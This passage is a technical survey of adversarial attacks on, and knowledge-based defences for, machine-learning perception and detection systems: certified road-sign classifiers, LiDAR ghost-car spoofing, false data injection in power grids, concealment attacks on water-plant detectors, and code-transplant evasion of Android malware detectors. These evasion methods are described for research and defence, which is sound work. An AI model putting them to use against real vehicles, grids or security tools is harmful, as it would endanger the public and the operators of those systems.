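In the first case, the system's probability could fall below 0.5 even though neither detector's could. Requiring the detectors to agree makes a true stop sign harder to certify, but also makes a false one harder to produce. If an attacker could raise the two detectors' probabilities to at most 0.6 and 0.7 on a speed limit sign, the attacker could fool either detector, but the joint probability could not exceed 0.42, which is too low to fool the system.

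The calculation covers an attack on both detectors at once, because it uses the worst value of each. It may underestimate the system's resistance, since the change that does the most damage to one detector may do little to the other. The multiplication also assumes that the detectors fail independently.

### Why many connected rules are hard to handle

Two yes-or-no detectors have four possible combinations of answers, and n have 2ⁿ. With soft rules, the probability of an answer is a sum over all these combinations, each weighted by the rules it satisfies. Detectors that share no rules can be treated separately, so 40 detectors in 20 unconnected pairs need only 80 combinations. If rules connect all 40, there are about 1.1 trillion.

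Some rule sets have a structure that allows shortcuts in computing the probability, but no known method is fast for all rule sets. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the combinations of true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is in general at least as hard as computing the probability.

Certification adds a second search, because each detector now has a range instead of one probability. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, explain that the extreme results occur when each detector is at the top or bottom of its range. With n detectors, an exact method may therefore have to compute a full sum for each of 2ⁿ combinations, so practical systems have to avoid some of this work.

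### The sensing-reasoning pipeline

Yang and colleagues' sensing-reasoning pipeline uses neural networks for sensing, then combines their outputs using soft rules, much as KEMLP does. The final probability is one sum divided by another. Their method finds the worst case for each sum separately, with adjustable terms that keep the resulting range from becoming too wide. This avoids the search over ends of ranges, but the set of rules must still be small or simple enough for a program to compute both sums exactly.

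The test used photographs of 18 kinds of primate. The system had 25 detectors, one for each kind and one for each of seven groups, such as "great ape" and "monkey". The rules placed each kind in its group and excluded incompatible answers. The table gives the results for σ = 0.25.

| Attack distance | Detectors attacked | Certified and correct, no rules | Certified and correct, with rules | Certified but wrong, with rules |
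|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 53.1% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 20.2% | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 20.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% |

The large gains depend on the assumption that the attack affects only some of the detectors, chosen at random. All 25 receive the same photograph, so a single change could affect them all. These figures therefore don't certify the system against an attacker who can make any change to the image within the distance.

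The last column is also evidence against the paper's claim that domain knowledge often helps ensure that certified answers are correct. With rules, up to a tenth of all answers in this test were certified but wrong, whereas every certified answer was correct without them.

A second test attacked every detector. The system extracted share prices from 4,810 news articles about nine companies. Its rules required the prices on two consecutive days to match the reported direction and percentage of change. When the attack lowered each detector's confidence in its leading answer by 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. When the attack lowered confidence by 0.9, certified accuracy was 58.8% with the rules and 38.4% without them. Yang and colleagues changed the confidence values directly, not the articles, so the result doesn't show how many words an attacker would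 have to alter.

### CARE

*CARE* (2022) applies smoothing to the whole system. It runs all the detectors and the reasoning step on each noisy copy of an image and counts the final answer as one vote. It therefore doesn't have to pass ranges of detector outputs through the rules, and its certificate covers changes that affect every detector.

CARE still needs a fast reasoning step, because the 163 yes-or-no outputs in its animal test have about 10⁴⁹ possible combinations. It trains a graph network, a neural network whose connections follow the rules, to approximate exact inference. Training alternates between improving this approximation and adjusting the weights of the rules. The running time grows in proportion to the number of connections instead of doubling with each output. A poor approximation can make answers less accurate, but the certificate remains valid because it applies to whatever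 the finished system does.

The table compares the combined system's certified accuracy with that of the best method that used no rules. For PDF files, the radius is the number of features an attacker may change.

| Data | Rules | Radius | Best without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2, 50 animals | 1,590 | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Word50, 50 five-letter words | 1,050 | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
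| GTSRB, 12 road signs | 58 | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | 40 | 7 features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The paper's summary gives a much larger gain for PDF files, from 22.6% to 54.5%. That comparison leaves out a network trained on the same extra labels as CARE but without rules, which reached 53.8%. Nearly all the improvement at that radius was therefore possible without the rules. On the animals, the same kind of network reached only 34.0%, so extra labels alone don't explain the gain there.

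Word50 suits the method well because any three letters in known positions identify one of the 50 words, so a word can still be identified after an attacker falsifies two letters. However, part of CARE's gain comes from reading words against cluttered backgrounds, even without an attack. CARE read up to 97% of the unaltered words, while no method without rules read more than 59%.

KEMLP's gain on road signs was far larger than CARE's, probably because the attacks on KEMLP targeted only the main model, while CARE's certificate has to cover attacks on every detector. The methods CARE was compared with already used smoothing, so CARE had less room to improve on them.

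Adding knowledge steadily raised certified accuracy on the animal data. With σ at 1 and a radius of 2.0, accuracy was 29.2% with 10 attribute and group detectors, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. The best competing method reached 36.0% at this radius, more than the system achieved with 10 detectors, although *CARE* claims that the system beats its competitors even with that number.

Certification requires a lot of computation. CARE has a main classifier, 85 attribute detectors and detectors for 28 animal groups, so certifying one image with 10,000 noisy copies takes at least 860,000 network evaluations. The team certified 500 animal images and used four graphics cards for its experiments.

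### COLEP

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) certifies a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees the set will include the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Conformal prediction measures how badly the true label fits each held-out example, then chooses a cutoff that about 90% of the examples pass. For a new image, the set contains every label that passes.

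The 90% guarantee depends on new images resembling the held-out ones, which attacked images don't. COLEP therefore calculates how badly each held-out example could score if an attacker changed it as much as the limit allows, and sets the cutoff from those worst scores. The sets become larger, but the guarantee still holds under attack. The 90% is an average over many images, whereas a CARE certificate applies to a single image.

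COLEP combines the rules using probabilistic circuits, similar to the one in DeepProbLog, which compute the required sums exactly. It puts each kind of knowledge, such as shape, colour or content, in its own circuit and takes a weighted average of the results. This keeps each circuit smaller but prevents a shape rule and a colour rule from interacting directly.

The octagon rule shows how much one soft rule can do. Suppose the main model gives a speed limit sign a probability of 0.9 of being a stop sign and the octagon detector gives 0. With a rule weight of w, the corrected probability is:

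0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^w)

Kang and colleagues used a weight of 1.5 in their experiments, which lowers the probability to 0.67. The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to bring the probability below 0.5. To compute a certificate, COLEP uses whichever end of each detector's range favours the attacker. If an attack could raise the octagon probability to 0.2, the upper limit on the probability of "stop sign" would be 0.77.

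The team certified the system at distances of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and reports higher certified coverage than Gendler and colleagues' smoothing method, which uses no rules. The next table shows the results under AutoAttack at a distance of 0.25. Coverage is the share of images whose set contained the true answer, and a smaller set is more useful.

| Data | Rules | Coverage, no rules | Coverage, COLEP | Average set size, no rules | Average set size, COLEP |
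|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 28 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 2.36 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 91.0% | 92.3% | 3.56 | 2.55 |
| AwA2 | 187 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 5.98 | 4.57 |

Road signs again showed the smallest improvement. Among the sign rules, those about colour raised certified coverage most, probably because colours are easier to detect reliably than shapes.

The circuits add little computing time. One pass through COLEP took 13.5 milliseconds on road signs, compared with 13.2 milliseconds for a standard model, assuming enough hardware to run the detectors in parallel. Certification is much slower because it used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. At that speed, processing them one at a time would take over 22 minutes. Processing them in batches is much faster, but still too slow for a moving car.

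### Verifying the network and the rules together

Manginas and colleagues use formal verification, which derives limits from the network's calculations and needs no random noise. It replaces each number in the input with a range and tracks the ranges through every layer. The resulting certificate is a mathematical proof, whereas a certificate from smoothing is statistical and has a small chance of being wrong.

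The method first compiles the rules into a similar circuit. This can be very slow for complicated rules, but engineers need to do it only once. They then attach the circuit to the end of the neural networks, so the whole system becomes a single calculation that existing verification programs can read.

In their driving example, one network looks for red lights and for cars in front, while another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. If the probabilities of the two actions add up to 1, the probability that the rules hold is:

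P(brake) + P(accelerate) × [1 − P(red light)] × [1 − P(car in front)]

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The system is robust on an image if this value stays above 0.5 for every permitted change.

Suppose an attack can move the probability of braking between 0.6 and 0.8, of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and of a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9. The exact range for the result is 0.612 to 0.83. Simple range arithmetic gives 0.606 to 0.86 because it does not account for accelerating becoming less likely as braking becomes more likely. The wider range is still safe to use, since it contains the exact one, but over many steps the errors add up and some robust images are not certified.

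This approximation avoids trying every combination of ends. Manginas and colleagues report that it scales exponentially better than methods that rely on exact solvers. They tested its scaling on a task that adds handwritten digits. They also verified a safety rule on real driving images with two six-layer networks, which are far smaller than today's vision models.

### What no certificate covers

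Attacks on real signs usually fall far outside the radius. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, a black sticker covering 6 by 6 white pixels changes 108 colour values by 1 each, a distance of 10.4. The largest radius in CARE's road-sign tests was 1.2. A shadow or small rotation that a person would hardly notice can also exceed that radius. A backdoor trigger can lie outside it too, so a certificate for a clean image doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

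The proof holds even if the rules are false. Kang and colleagues give "speed limit signs are square" as an example of a rule for German road signs, but German speed limit signs are round. The mistake may be in the text and not in the program, but the mathematics would still work with the false rule and could certify a wrong answer that the rule had caused. They assume that attackers can't alter the rules, and treat finding mistakes in the rules as a separate task to complete before the system goes into use.

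The formal description of the task can also be wrong even when every rule is true. In the driving example, the rule applies to the detector's output, not to what is on the road. Suppose there is a red light and no car in front, but an attack lowers the red-light probability to 0.05 and the braking probability to 0.1. The probability that the rules hold is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, so the system passes the check while the car accelerates through the light. To exclude this case, engineers would also have to certify that the detector keeps detecting a red light in images that contain one, which requires correctly labelled images.

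## Vehicles, power grids and industrial control

A certificate covers small changes to one image, but an attacker on a real road can make much larger ones. Physical systems offer another kind of protection, because several sensors measure the same process and their readings must be consistent with the laws of physics. The current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out, and a solid car blocks the view of whatever is behind it. An attacker who falsifies one reading must falsify others to match.

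That is difficult for an attacker who controls only some of the sensors. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual situation in a power grid. The sensors are spread over a wide area and hard to guard, so an attacker can take over some of them, but can't read or change the rest. The model that analyses the readings runs in a well-protected control centre. The attacker also has to finish before the next round of readings, which comes every 2 to 4 seconds in a traditional grid control system.

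Some of the experiments below were pure simulation, and others altered recorded data. A few used a test bed, which is a small working plant built for research, or a car on a road. None used a vehicle fleet, grid or plant in routine service.

### Laser scanners and ghost cars

Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR, a scanner that fires laser pulses in all directions and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker at the roadside can fire a laser back at the scanner and add false points. If the detection model mistakes these points for a car just ahead, the vehicle may brake hard and injure its passengers.

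Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that about 60 false points could make three different models report a car 5 to 8 metres ahead, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. The models had learned that a car can return very few points, as it does when another vehicle partly hides it, but not that a hidden car must have something in front of it. They therefore accepted the false cars, which had nothing in front of them.

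The team's defence, CARLO, checks each reported car using two ratios:

free-space ratio = empty cells inside the car's box / all cells inside the box

penetration ratio = points behind the box / all points in the scanner's line of view through the box

A real car blocks the laser, so few points lie behind it and most of the space inside the box is hidden from the scanner. Most pulses pass through a ghost car and hit whatever is behind it. The free-space ratio separates real cars from ghosts more reliably but takes about 100 milliseconds per car. The penetration ratio takes about 5 milliseconds but is less reliable because of reflections from the ground. CARLO uses the penetration ratio for clear cases and the free-space ratio for the rest, averaging 8.5 milliseconds per car overall.

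The team digitally added false points to recorded drives from the public KITTI dataset. CARLO cut the strongest attack's success rate from over 95% to under 9.5%, and the average success rate across attacks with CARLO was 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were fake, and the real cars it flagged by mistake were all at least 40 metres away. However, the team had put fake cars into the test scenes. On an ordinary road, where fake cars are very rare, most of the objects it flagged would probably be real.

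Retraining two of the models on scenes containing ghosts was much less effective. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on one model and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other, and both became more than 10% worse at detecting real cars that were hard to see. A redesigned network that made better use of the scanner's viewpoint, which shows when one object blocks another, reduced the average success rate to 2.3%.

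Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how CARLO worked and tried to make the model draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but this result depends on the attacker's equipment, which could add at most 200 points. An attacker who could produce a much denser ghost would leave less empty space inside the box and fewer points behind it.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses movement as another check, predicting where each object should be from its earlier motion and comparing this with the scanner's reading. A prototype detected false cars with a 98% success rate and ran 41 times a second. But in 2022, the trade publication Power Systems Design reported, researchers at Duke University demonstrated an attack that, without being detected, makes real objects nearby seem closer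 or farther away than they are. They suggested that cars might need three-dimensional cameras or data from other cars nearby.

When vehicles share data, one of them can attack the others by sending false observations. *GCP* (2025) checks whether the vehicles' reports agree in space and over time. It improved detection accuracy by up to 34.69% over earlier defences under one type of attack, but by only 5–8% under others. *AD$^2$* (2026) checks for the same kind of agreement within a single car, using a classifier trained to compare overlapping camera views and successive frames.

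### Checking whether an object moves as it should

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether the way an object moves in camera footage matches the detector's label. An attacker might put a screen on the back of a car and show a pattern that makes the vehicle behind classify the car as a person, but the car still moves like a car. PercepGuard tracks the box around the object through successive frames, and a small neural network classifies the object from the box's shape and movement. If the result differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

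PercepGuard uses movement to distinguish a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car from a car ahead that the detector has mislabelled as a pedestrian. The earlier check on which objects appear together can't do this, because it uses single frames. PercepGuard needs only five frames, or 0.17 seconds of video. It learns how objects move from examples, because nobody can define a pedestrian's movement as exactly as the octagonal shape of a stop sign. It therefore depends on its training data, and the team warns against training it on American roads and then using it in Britain.

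On recordings of American driving, PercepGuard detected nearly all attacks by people who did not know it was in use. The detection rate fell to 86% when the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked and could alter a large patch of the image, and to 42% when such an attacker could alter everything except the sky.

The team then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. An attacker may be able to stretch the box into the shape of a person, but the defence can still detect the attack because a person doesn't keep pace with a car on a motorway. The next table shows simulated attacks by someone who knows the defence and controls different sensors.

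| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and laser scanner | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

The speed sensor matters more than the scanner because PercepGuard can partly infer relative speed from the changing size of the box. Each added input helps only while it can be trusted. An attacker who controlled all three sensors did better than one who faced the camera-only version, although the two tests used different data.

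False alarms are a serious problem. PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of clean objects on recorded drives and 8% in simulation. If a car tracks 20 objects at once and errors are independent, the 5% rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

In the road tests, one vehicle followed another in a campus car park and street while a 40-inch screen and a projector displayed pictures and patterns on the vehicle in front. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which the screen showed pictures of people while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal walking speed. The road tests did not include the patches that had worked best in simulation because the screen was too small for them. The team estimated that those patches would need a 120-inch display costing about $40,000.

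In an independent test of PercepGuard, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781. The originally reported detection and false-alarm rates would give an F1 score of about 0.97 with equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences.

PercepGuard has the most trouble detecting attacks that keep an object's movement plausible. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts an object's apparent position without changing its label. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. It was designed to catch false labels, so this attack is outside its purpose, but a car would still plan its route around the wrong position. *FlyTrap* (2025) presents an attack that draws a camera-guided drone towards the target it is tracking. PercepGuard flagged 2.8%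 of attacks in the version designed to stay consistent, which is lower than the share of clean objects it flags by mistake.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that uses a fixed pattern to make an object appear to move. As the viewing angle changes, the object's estimated position shifts smoothly from frame to frame, which can cause a vehicle to brake unnecessarily. The paper reports tests of the attack on public datasets and concludes that combining sensors and checking consistency reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

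PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), makes such attacks harder by checking more properties at once. It places all objects in a three-dimensional model of the scene and uses their size, texture, behaviour (such as turning right) and interactions (such as one car following another). Rules identify the interactions, and a trained network recognises the behaviour. The system then finds the set of labels that best fits all this evidence, much as KEMLP does for road signs, so it can correct a label as well as reject it.

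On recorded and simulated data, PhySense detected attacks with over 99% accuracy and corrected labels with 98% accuracy on average. The team also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and reported similar results, though slightly worse when one object hid another. This is far more driving than PercepGuard's 45 short videos, but too little to measure how the system handles events that occur once in hundreds of hours.

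### State estimation and false data injection

Grid operators were checking readings against physical laws long before they used neural networks. A control centre can't measure everything directly, so it calculates the state of the grid, meaning the voltage at each junction, from the available meters. Li and colleagues give the standard simplified model:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the state, z is the set of meter readings and e is the error in them. H is a table of numbers, derived from the grid's layout, that converts any state into the readings it should produce. The program finds the state that best fits the readings and then calculates the residual, the difference between the actual readings and those that state should produce. A large residual suggests a faulty meter, and the program removes that meter's reading.

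For example, suppose a line splits in two, with meter 1 measuring the current before the split and meters 2 and 3 measuring the branches. The check is that meter 1's reading must equal the sum of the other two. The figures, in amperes, are invented.

| Case | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Attacker alters meter 1 | 120 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
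| Attacker alters meters 1 and 2 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

When the attacker alters only meter 1, the flows no longer balance. The check doesn't show which meter is wrong, because the best fit leaves all three about 6.7 amperes off. When the attacker raises meters 1 and 2 by the same amount, the flows balance and the check passes. The operator believes the first branch carries 80 amperes when it carries 60, and might reroute power to relieve an overload that doesn't exist.

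Liu and colleagues described this attack, called false data injection, in 2009. The residual check was designed for meters that fail separately. If the false readings exactly match what the grid would produce in another possible state, the residual doesn't grow. In the example, securing any two meters would prevent the attack, since two true readings determine the third.

### Adding grid equations to a learned detector

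Because consistent false data passes the residual check, researchers trained neural networks to recognise it from past examples. Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, combined such a network with the equations of the grid. Their network treats the grid as a graph of junctions and lines. They trained the network with a rule penalty based on the laws that link power, voltage and current. For active power, the law is:

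P = V × I × cos(θ − δ)

P is the power, V and I are the sizes of the voltage and current, and θ and δ are their phase angles. The penalty has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the ordinary loss. The paper's formula for reactive power also has a cosine where it should have a sine, which may only be a misprint.

The team trained the detectors on two kinds of false data and tested them on a third, in which the attacker moves load between junctions while keeping the total the same. They used seven standard benchmark grids with 14 to 200 junctions. On average, the combined detector caught about 87% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. GraphSAGE, the best network without the equations, caught 83%, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

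The team trained three network designs both with and without the equations, so the published figures allow a comparison within each design. This is better than comparing two different networks, where a gap of four points can't be attributed to the equations.

| Network design | Attacks detected, data only | Attacks detected, with equations |
|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | 53% | 87% |
| Graph convolutional network | 70% | 82% |
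| Graph diffusion network | 75% | 74% |

The equations greatly improved two designs and made the third slightly worse. The team did not report a version of GraphSAGE, the strongest data-only design, with the equations, so they might have improved it too.

Elnour and colleagues attribute the improvement to the large mismatches that the attacks left in the power-flow equations. Keeping the total load constant satisfies one physical law but not all of them. The results therefore give little evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who satisfies every equation it uses. The team also searched for the best places to add sensors. The added sensors raised the detection rate by 5 to 7 points on three grids but made detection slightly worse on two others.

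Physical laws can also make the state estimate itself more robust. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, built the laws into a neural network that estimates the state and compared it with an equivalent network without them. When an attacker manipulated the data at a critical junction, the network with the laws was, in the best case, about 93% more accurate.

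### When false readings obey the physics

Water systems and factories have the same weakness as grids. Many newer detectors for them use autoencoders, as SCEME does for objects in a picture, and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. The autoencoder learns from normal operation which readings go together, so nobody has to write down the physical relationships.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests how well attackers can hide from such a detector. In a replay attack, the attacker sends recordings of normal readings to the control room. In a consistent attack, the attacker chooses false readings that fit the relationships between sensors. The researchers tried both attacks on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on recorded data from a water test bed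 in Singapore with 82 sensors. The table shows the share of time under attack that the detector recognised. A controller is a small industrial computer that runs one part of the plant.

| Attacker's method | Simulated network | Test-bed data |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| Replay, one controller's sensors | 36% | 64% |
| Consistent, one controller's sensors, attacker knows the detector | 34% | 12% |
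| Consistent, one controller's sensors, attacker doesn't know the detector | 34% | 36% |

Replaying old sensor readings hides an attack very well when the attacker controls every sensor, but with fewer sensors, the old readings can contradict the live ones. In the simulated network, replaying individually chosen sensors raised more alarms than no concealment at all unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the sensors. But replaying only one controller's sensors in the same network still reduced detection from 60% to 36%. Attacks that keep the readings consistent with each other require control of far fewer sensors. On the test-bed data, falsifying 4 of the 82 sensors this way reduced detection from 68% to 12%.

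The team also ran the detector live on the test bed. In seven hours of normal operation, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, a rate of about seven a day. The team then disturbed the plant in five ways, and the detector detected four. When they repeated the disturbances with false readings designed to hide them, it detected none. The attacker's task was easier here than in the one-controller cases because the attacker could alter every sensor.

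Li and colleagues placed stricter limits on the attacker, who could not see the untouched sensors, had no access to the detector and had to obey the linear laws that connect the altered meters. On a simulated grid with 46 measured lines, a learned detector with 98.3% overall accuracy caught only 4% to 28% of the attacks. On recorded data from a water-treatment test bed, a similar detector caught 1% to 2%.

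The same experiments give a good reason to keep explicit physical laws alongside a learned detector. For comparison, the team used an earlier attack that learns the physical relationships from data instead of following exact equations. On the simulated grid, this attack evaded the learned detector every time, but over 90% of its false readings violated the grid equations, so the ordinary residual check would have removed them.

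Obeying the laws can also limit the damage an attacker does. In the water-treatment data, the consistent attacker's changes were only about a tenth as large as those of an attacker free to ignore the laws. The laws gave less protection in the grid, and with 15 altered meters the consistent attacker's changes were larger than the other's. Controlling more meters did not always help the attacker hide, because each additional meter can add laws to satisfy.

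A physical check can't detect false readings that satisfy every law it tests. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor's messages would stop an attacker from altering them on the way to the control room. But many plants have decades-old equipment that can't do this and is expensive to replace. A cheaper option may be to secure a few well-chosen meters, as in the three-meter example, so that the attacker can no longer make the other readings consistent.

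### Noise and unusual events

Readings from real meters never balance exactly, so a check needs a tolerance. Suppose each of the three current meters has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 ampere. The mismatch then has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 amperes. If the alarm sounds at three standard deviations, or 5.2 amperes, noise alone will trigger it in 0.27% of readings. With a reading every 4 seconds, that is about 58 false alarms a day from one junction.

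Raising the threshold to five standard deviations, or 8.7 amperes, reduces false alarms to about one every 80 days. But an attacker could then briefly add 5 amperes to a single meter with little risk of detection. Averaging 100 readings would cut the random noise to a tenth and expose this change, but collecting them takes nearly seven minutes, and the attack may have done its damage by then. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant error, such as the error from a badly calibrated meter. The tolerance also helps attackers who keep their false readings consistent, because they only need to estimate the laws approximately, as Li and colleagues point out.

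Unusual but genuine events also break the rules. A burst pipe makes the flow into a junction larger than the flow out. PercepGuard treats a moving stop sign as evidence of an attack, but American school buses carry stop signs that fold out from the side. A lorry carrying a car, or a pedestrian on an electric scooter, could also cause a false alarm in a check on movement.

An alarm about a burst pipe in a plant is useful even if nobody has attacked the plant. But a system that automatically discards readings that don't fit is dangerous, because it could discard true readings during an emergency. Man and colleagues recommend that their detector send a warning to the software that plans the car's movements instead of telling it to ignore the object. The car can then slow down for something that looks like a person but moves like a car, whichever it turns out to be.

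## Malware, intrusion and fraud detection

Someone who falsifies a meter reading has to keep it consistent with the other meters. People who alter malware, network traffic or loan applications face similar limits. Altered malware must still run and do its damage, altered traffic must obey the network protocol, and the total debt in a loan application must equal the sum of the separate debts. An input that meets the limits for its kind is called feasible.

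### One record and its constraints

A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Suppose a detector summarises one hijacked computer's traffic in a short record, and the attacker sends extra harmless data to make the traffic look like ordinary web browsing. The total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*). A packet can also hold at most 1,500 bytes. The figures below are invented.

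| Field | Original | Only the total changed | Feasible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Packets | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Total bytes | 6,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Bytes per connection | 600 | 600 | 6,000 |

Raising only the total to 60,000 bytes breaks both constraints, because 10 connections of 600 bytes add up to 6,000 bytes and 30 packets can hold at most 45,000. If the attacker keeps 10 connections, they must also raise the bytes per connection to 6,000 and the number of packets to at least 40. They could instead open 90 more connections and keep the bytes per connection at 600, but that would also take more packets.

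Rejecting records that break such constraints works best where the attacker fills in the fields, as on a loan form. It adds little where the defender's own software computes the fields from real traffic, because the attacker then sends packets rather than records, and the totals always agree.

Researchers also use constraints to generate realistic attacks for testing and training detectors. Changing a detector's numerical inputs directly is quick but can produce records that no real traffic would create.

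### Malware that still runs

Programs are harder to alter than records. A malware detector reduces a program to a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. An attacker who knows which features to change still has to produce a working program that has them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for attacks on real objects:

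- The attacker can make the changes automatically, for example by adding code.
- The program keeps its malicious function.
- The changes survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never runs.
- The program looks normal to a human analyst.

They then built an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four. Its main target was DREBIN, which gives each feature a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. The attack finds the 500 features that count most strongly towards "harmless", takes pieces of code with those features from real harmless apps, and inserts them into the malware. Each piece brings other features with it, some of which may make the app look more malicious, so the attack calculates the effect of the whole piece before using it. A condition that is always false stops the new code from running, but analysis tools can't easily tell that it is always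 false.

The team used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN recognised 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and the attack produced an undetected version of every recognised app that the transplanting software could process without an error. Most took less than 100 seconds. The team installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which shows that they still open but doesn't test every malicious function.

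The attack was equally successful against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights over more features. Before the attack, Sec-SVM recognised only 4,108 of the malicious apps. It forced the attacker to change more features, but this took little extra work because a single piece of transplanted code can change many at once. Counting changed features had therefore made Sec-SVM look more secure than it was.

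### Learning the constraints from data

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned constraints from data instead of writing them by hand. Their algorithm starts with every constraint it can express and deletes any that a record contradicts. For example, it might start with "SSH never uses TCP" and "SSH never uses UDP", where SSH is a remote-login service and TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data. The algorithm deletes the first constraint if it finds a single record of SSH over TCP, and keeps the second if no record shows SSH over UDP.

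The result depends heavily on the data, because a gap in the records leaves false constraints in place and a single faulty or planted record can delete a true one.

The team learned 5,330 constraints from NSL-KDD, a set of network records from 1999, and 1,995 from a set of about 10,000 phishing and legitimate web pages. They then attacked detectors with PGD, a standard method that repeatedly shifts the inputs in the direction that most increases the error. Up to 82% of the altered inputs broke at least one constraint.

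Another program tried to repair these examples by changing a few more fields, which restored up to 34% of the detector's accuracy. Some repaired examples no longer fooled the detector. The program couldn't repair others, about 40% on the phishing data, and the team counted these as correctly classified. Counting them this way is reasonable if the defender checks the constraints, but it means part of the gain doesn't come from the detector.

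Another attack, designed for constrained data, changes one field at a time. After ten rounds, at most 10% of its examples broke a constraint, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The program could repair nearly all of this attack's invalid examples. Attackers may not need to compute changes for each record separately. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) presents a method that computes one set of changes and applies it to many network records while obeying the constraints.

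Learned constraints would also raise many false alarms if used as a live filter. Sheatsley and colleagues learned constraints from the training records alone. In the test sets, 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the web pages broke at least one constraint, though none had been altered to fool the detector. At the 1.7% rate, 17,000 of every million network records would break a constraint. The team suggests operators could treat violations as a reason to look more closely or a sign that normal traffic has changed.

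The method also slows as the number of fields grows, because each added field multiplies the number of possible constraints. To make learning practical, the team cut the network data from 41 fields to 11, which reduced the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and realistic ones are slow to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter a malware record, while AIMED, a program that tries out changes and checks that the malware still works, took about 45 seconds to alter a real Windows file. At that speed, 1,500 files take nearly 19 hours. The team therefore tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, protects a detector against realistic attacks.

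For text, the unrealistic attack changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic one, TextFooler, substituted words of similar meaning, such as "faintly". A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the successful letter changes but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, which adjusts related fields together so a record stays feasible. All the FENCE botnet examples satisfied the constraints, and none of the PGD examples did.

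The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

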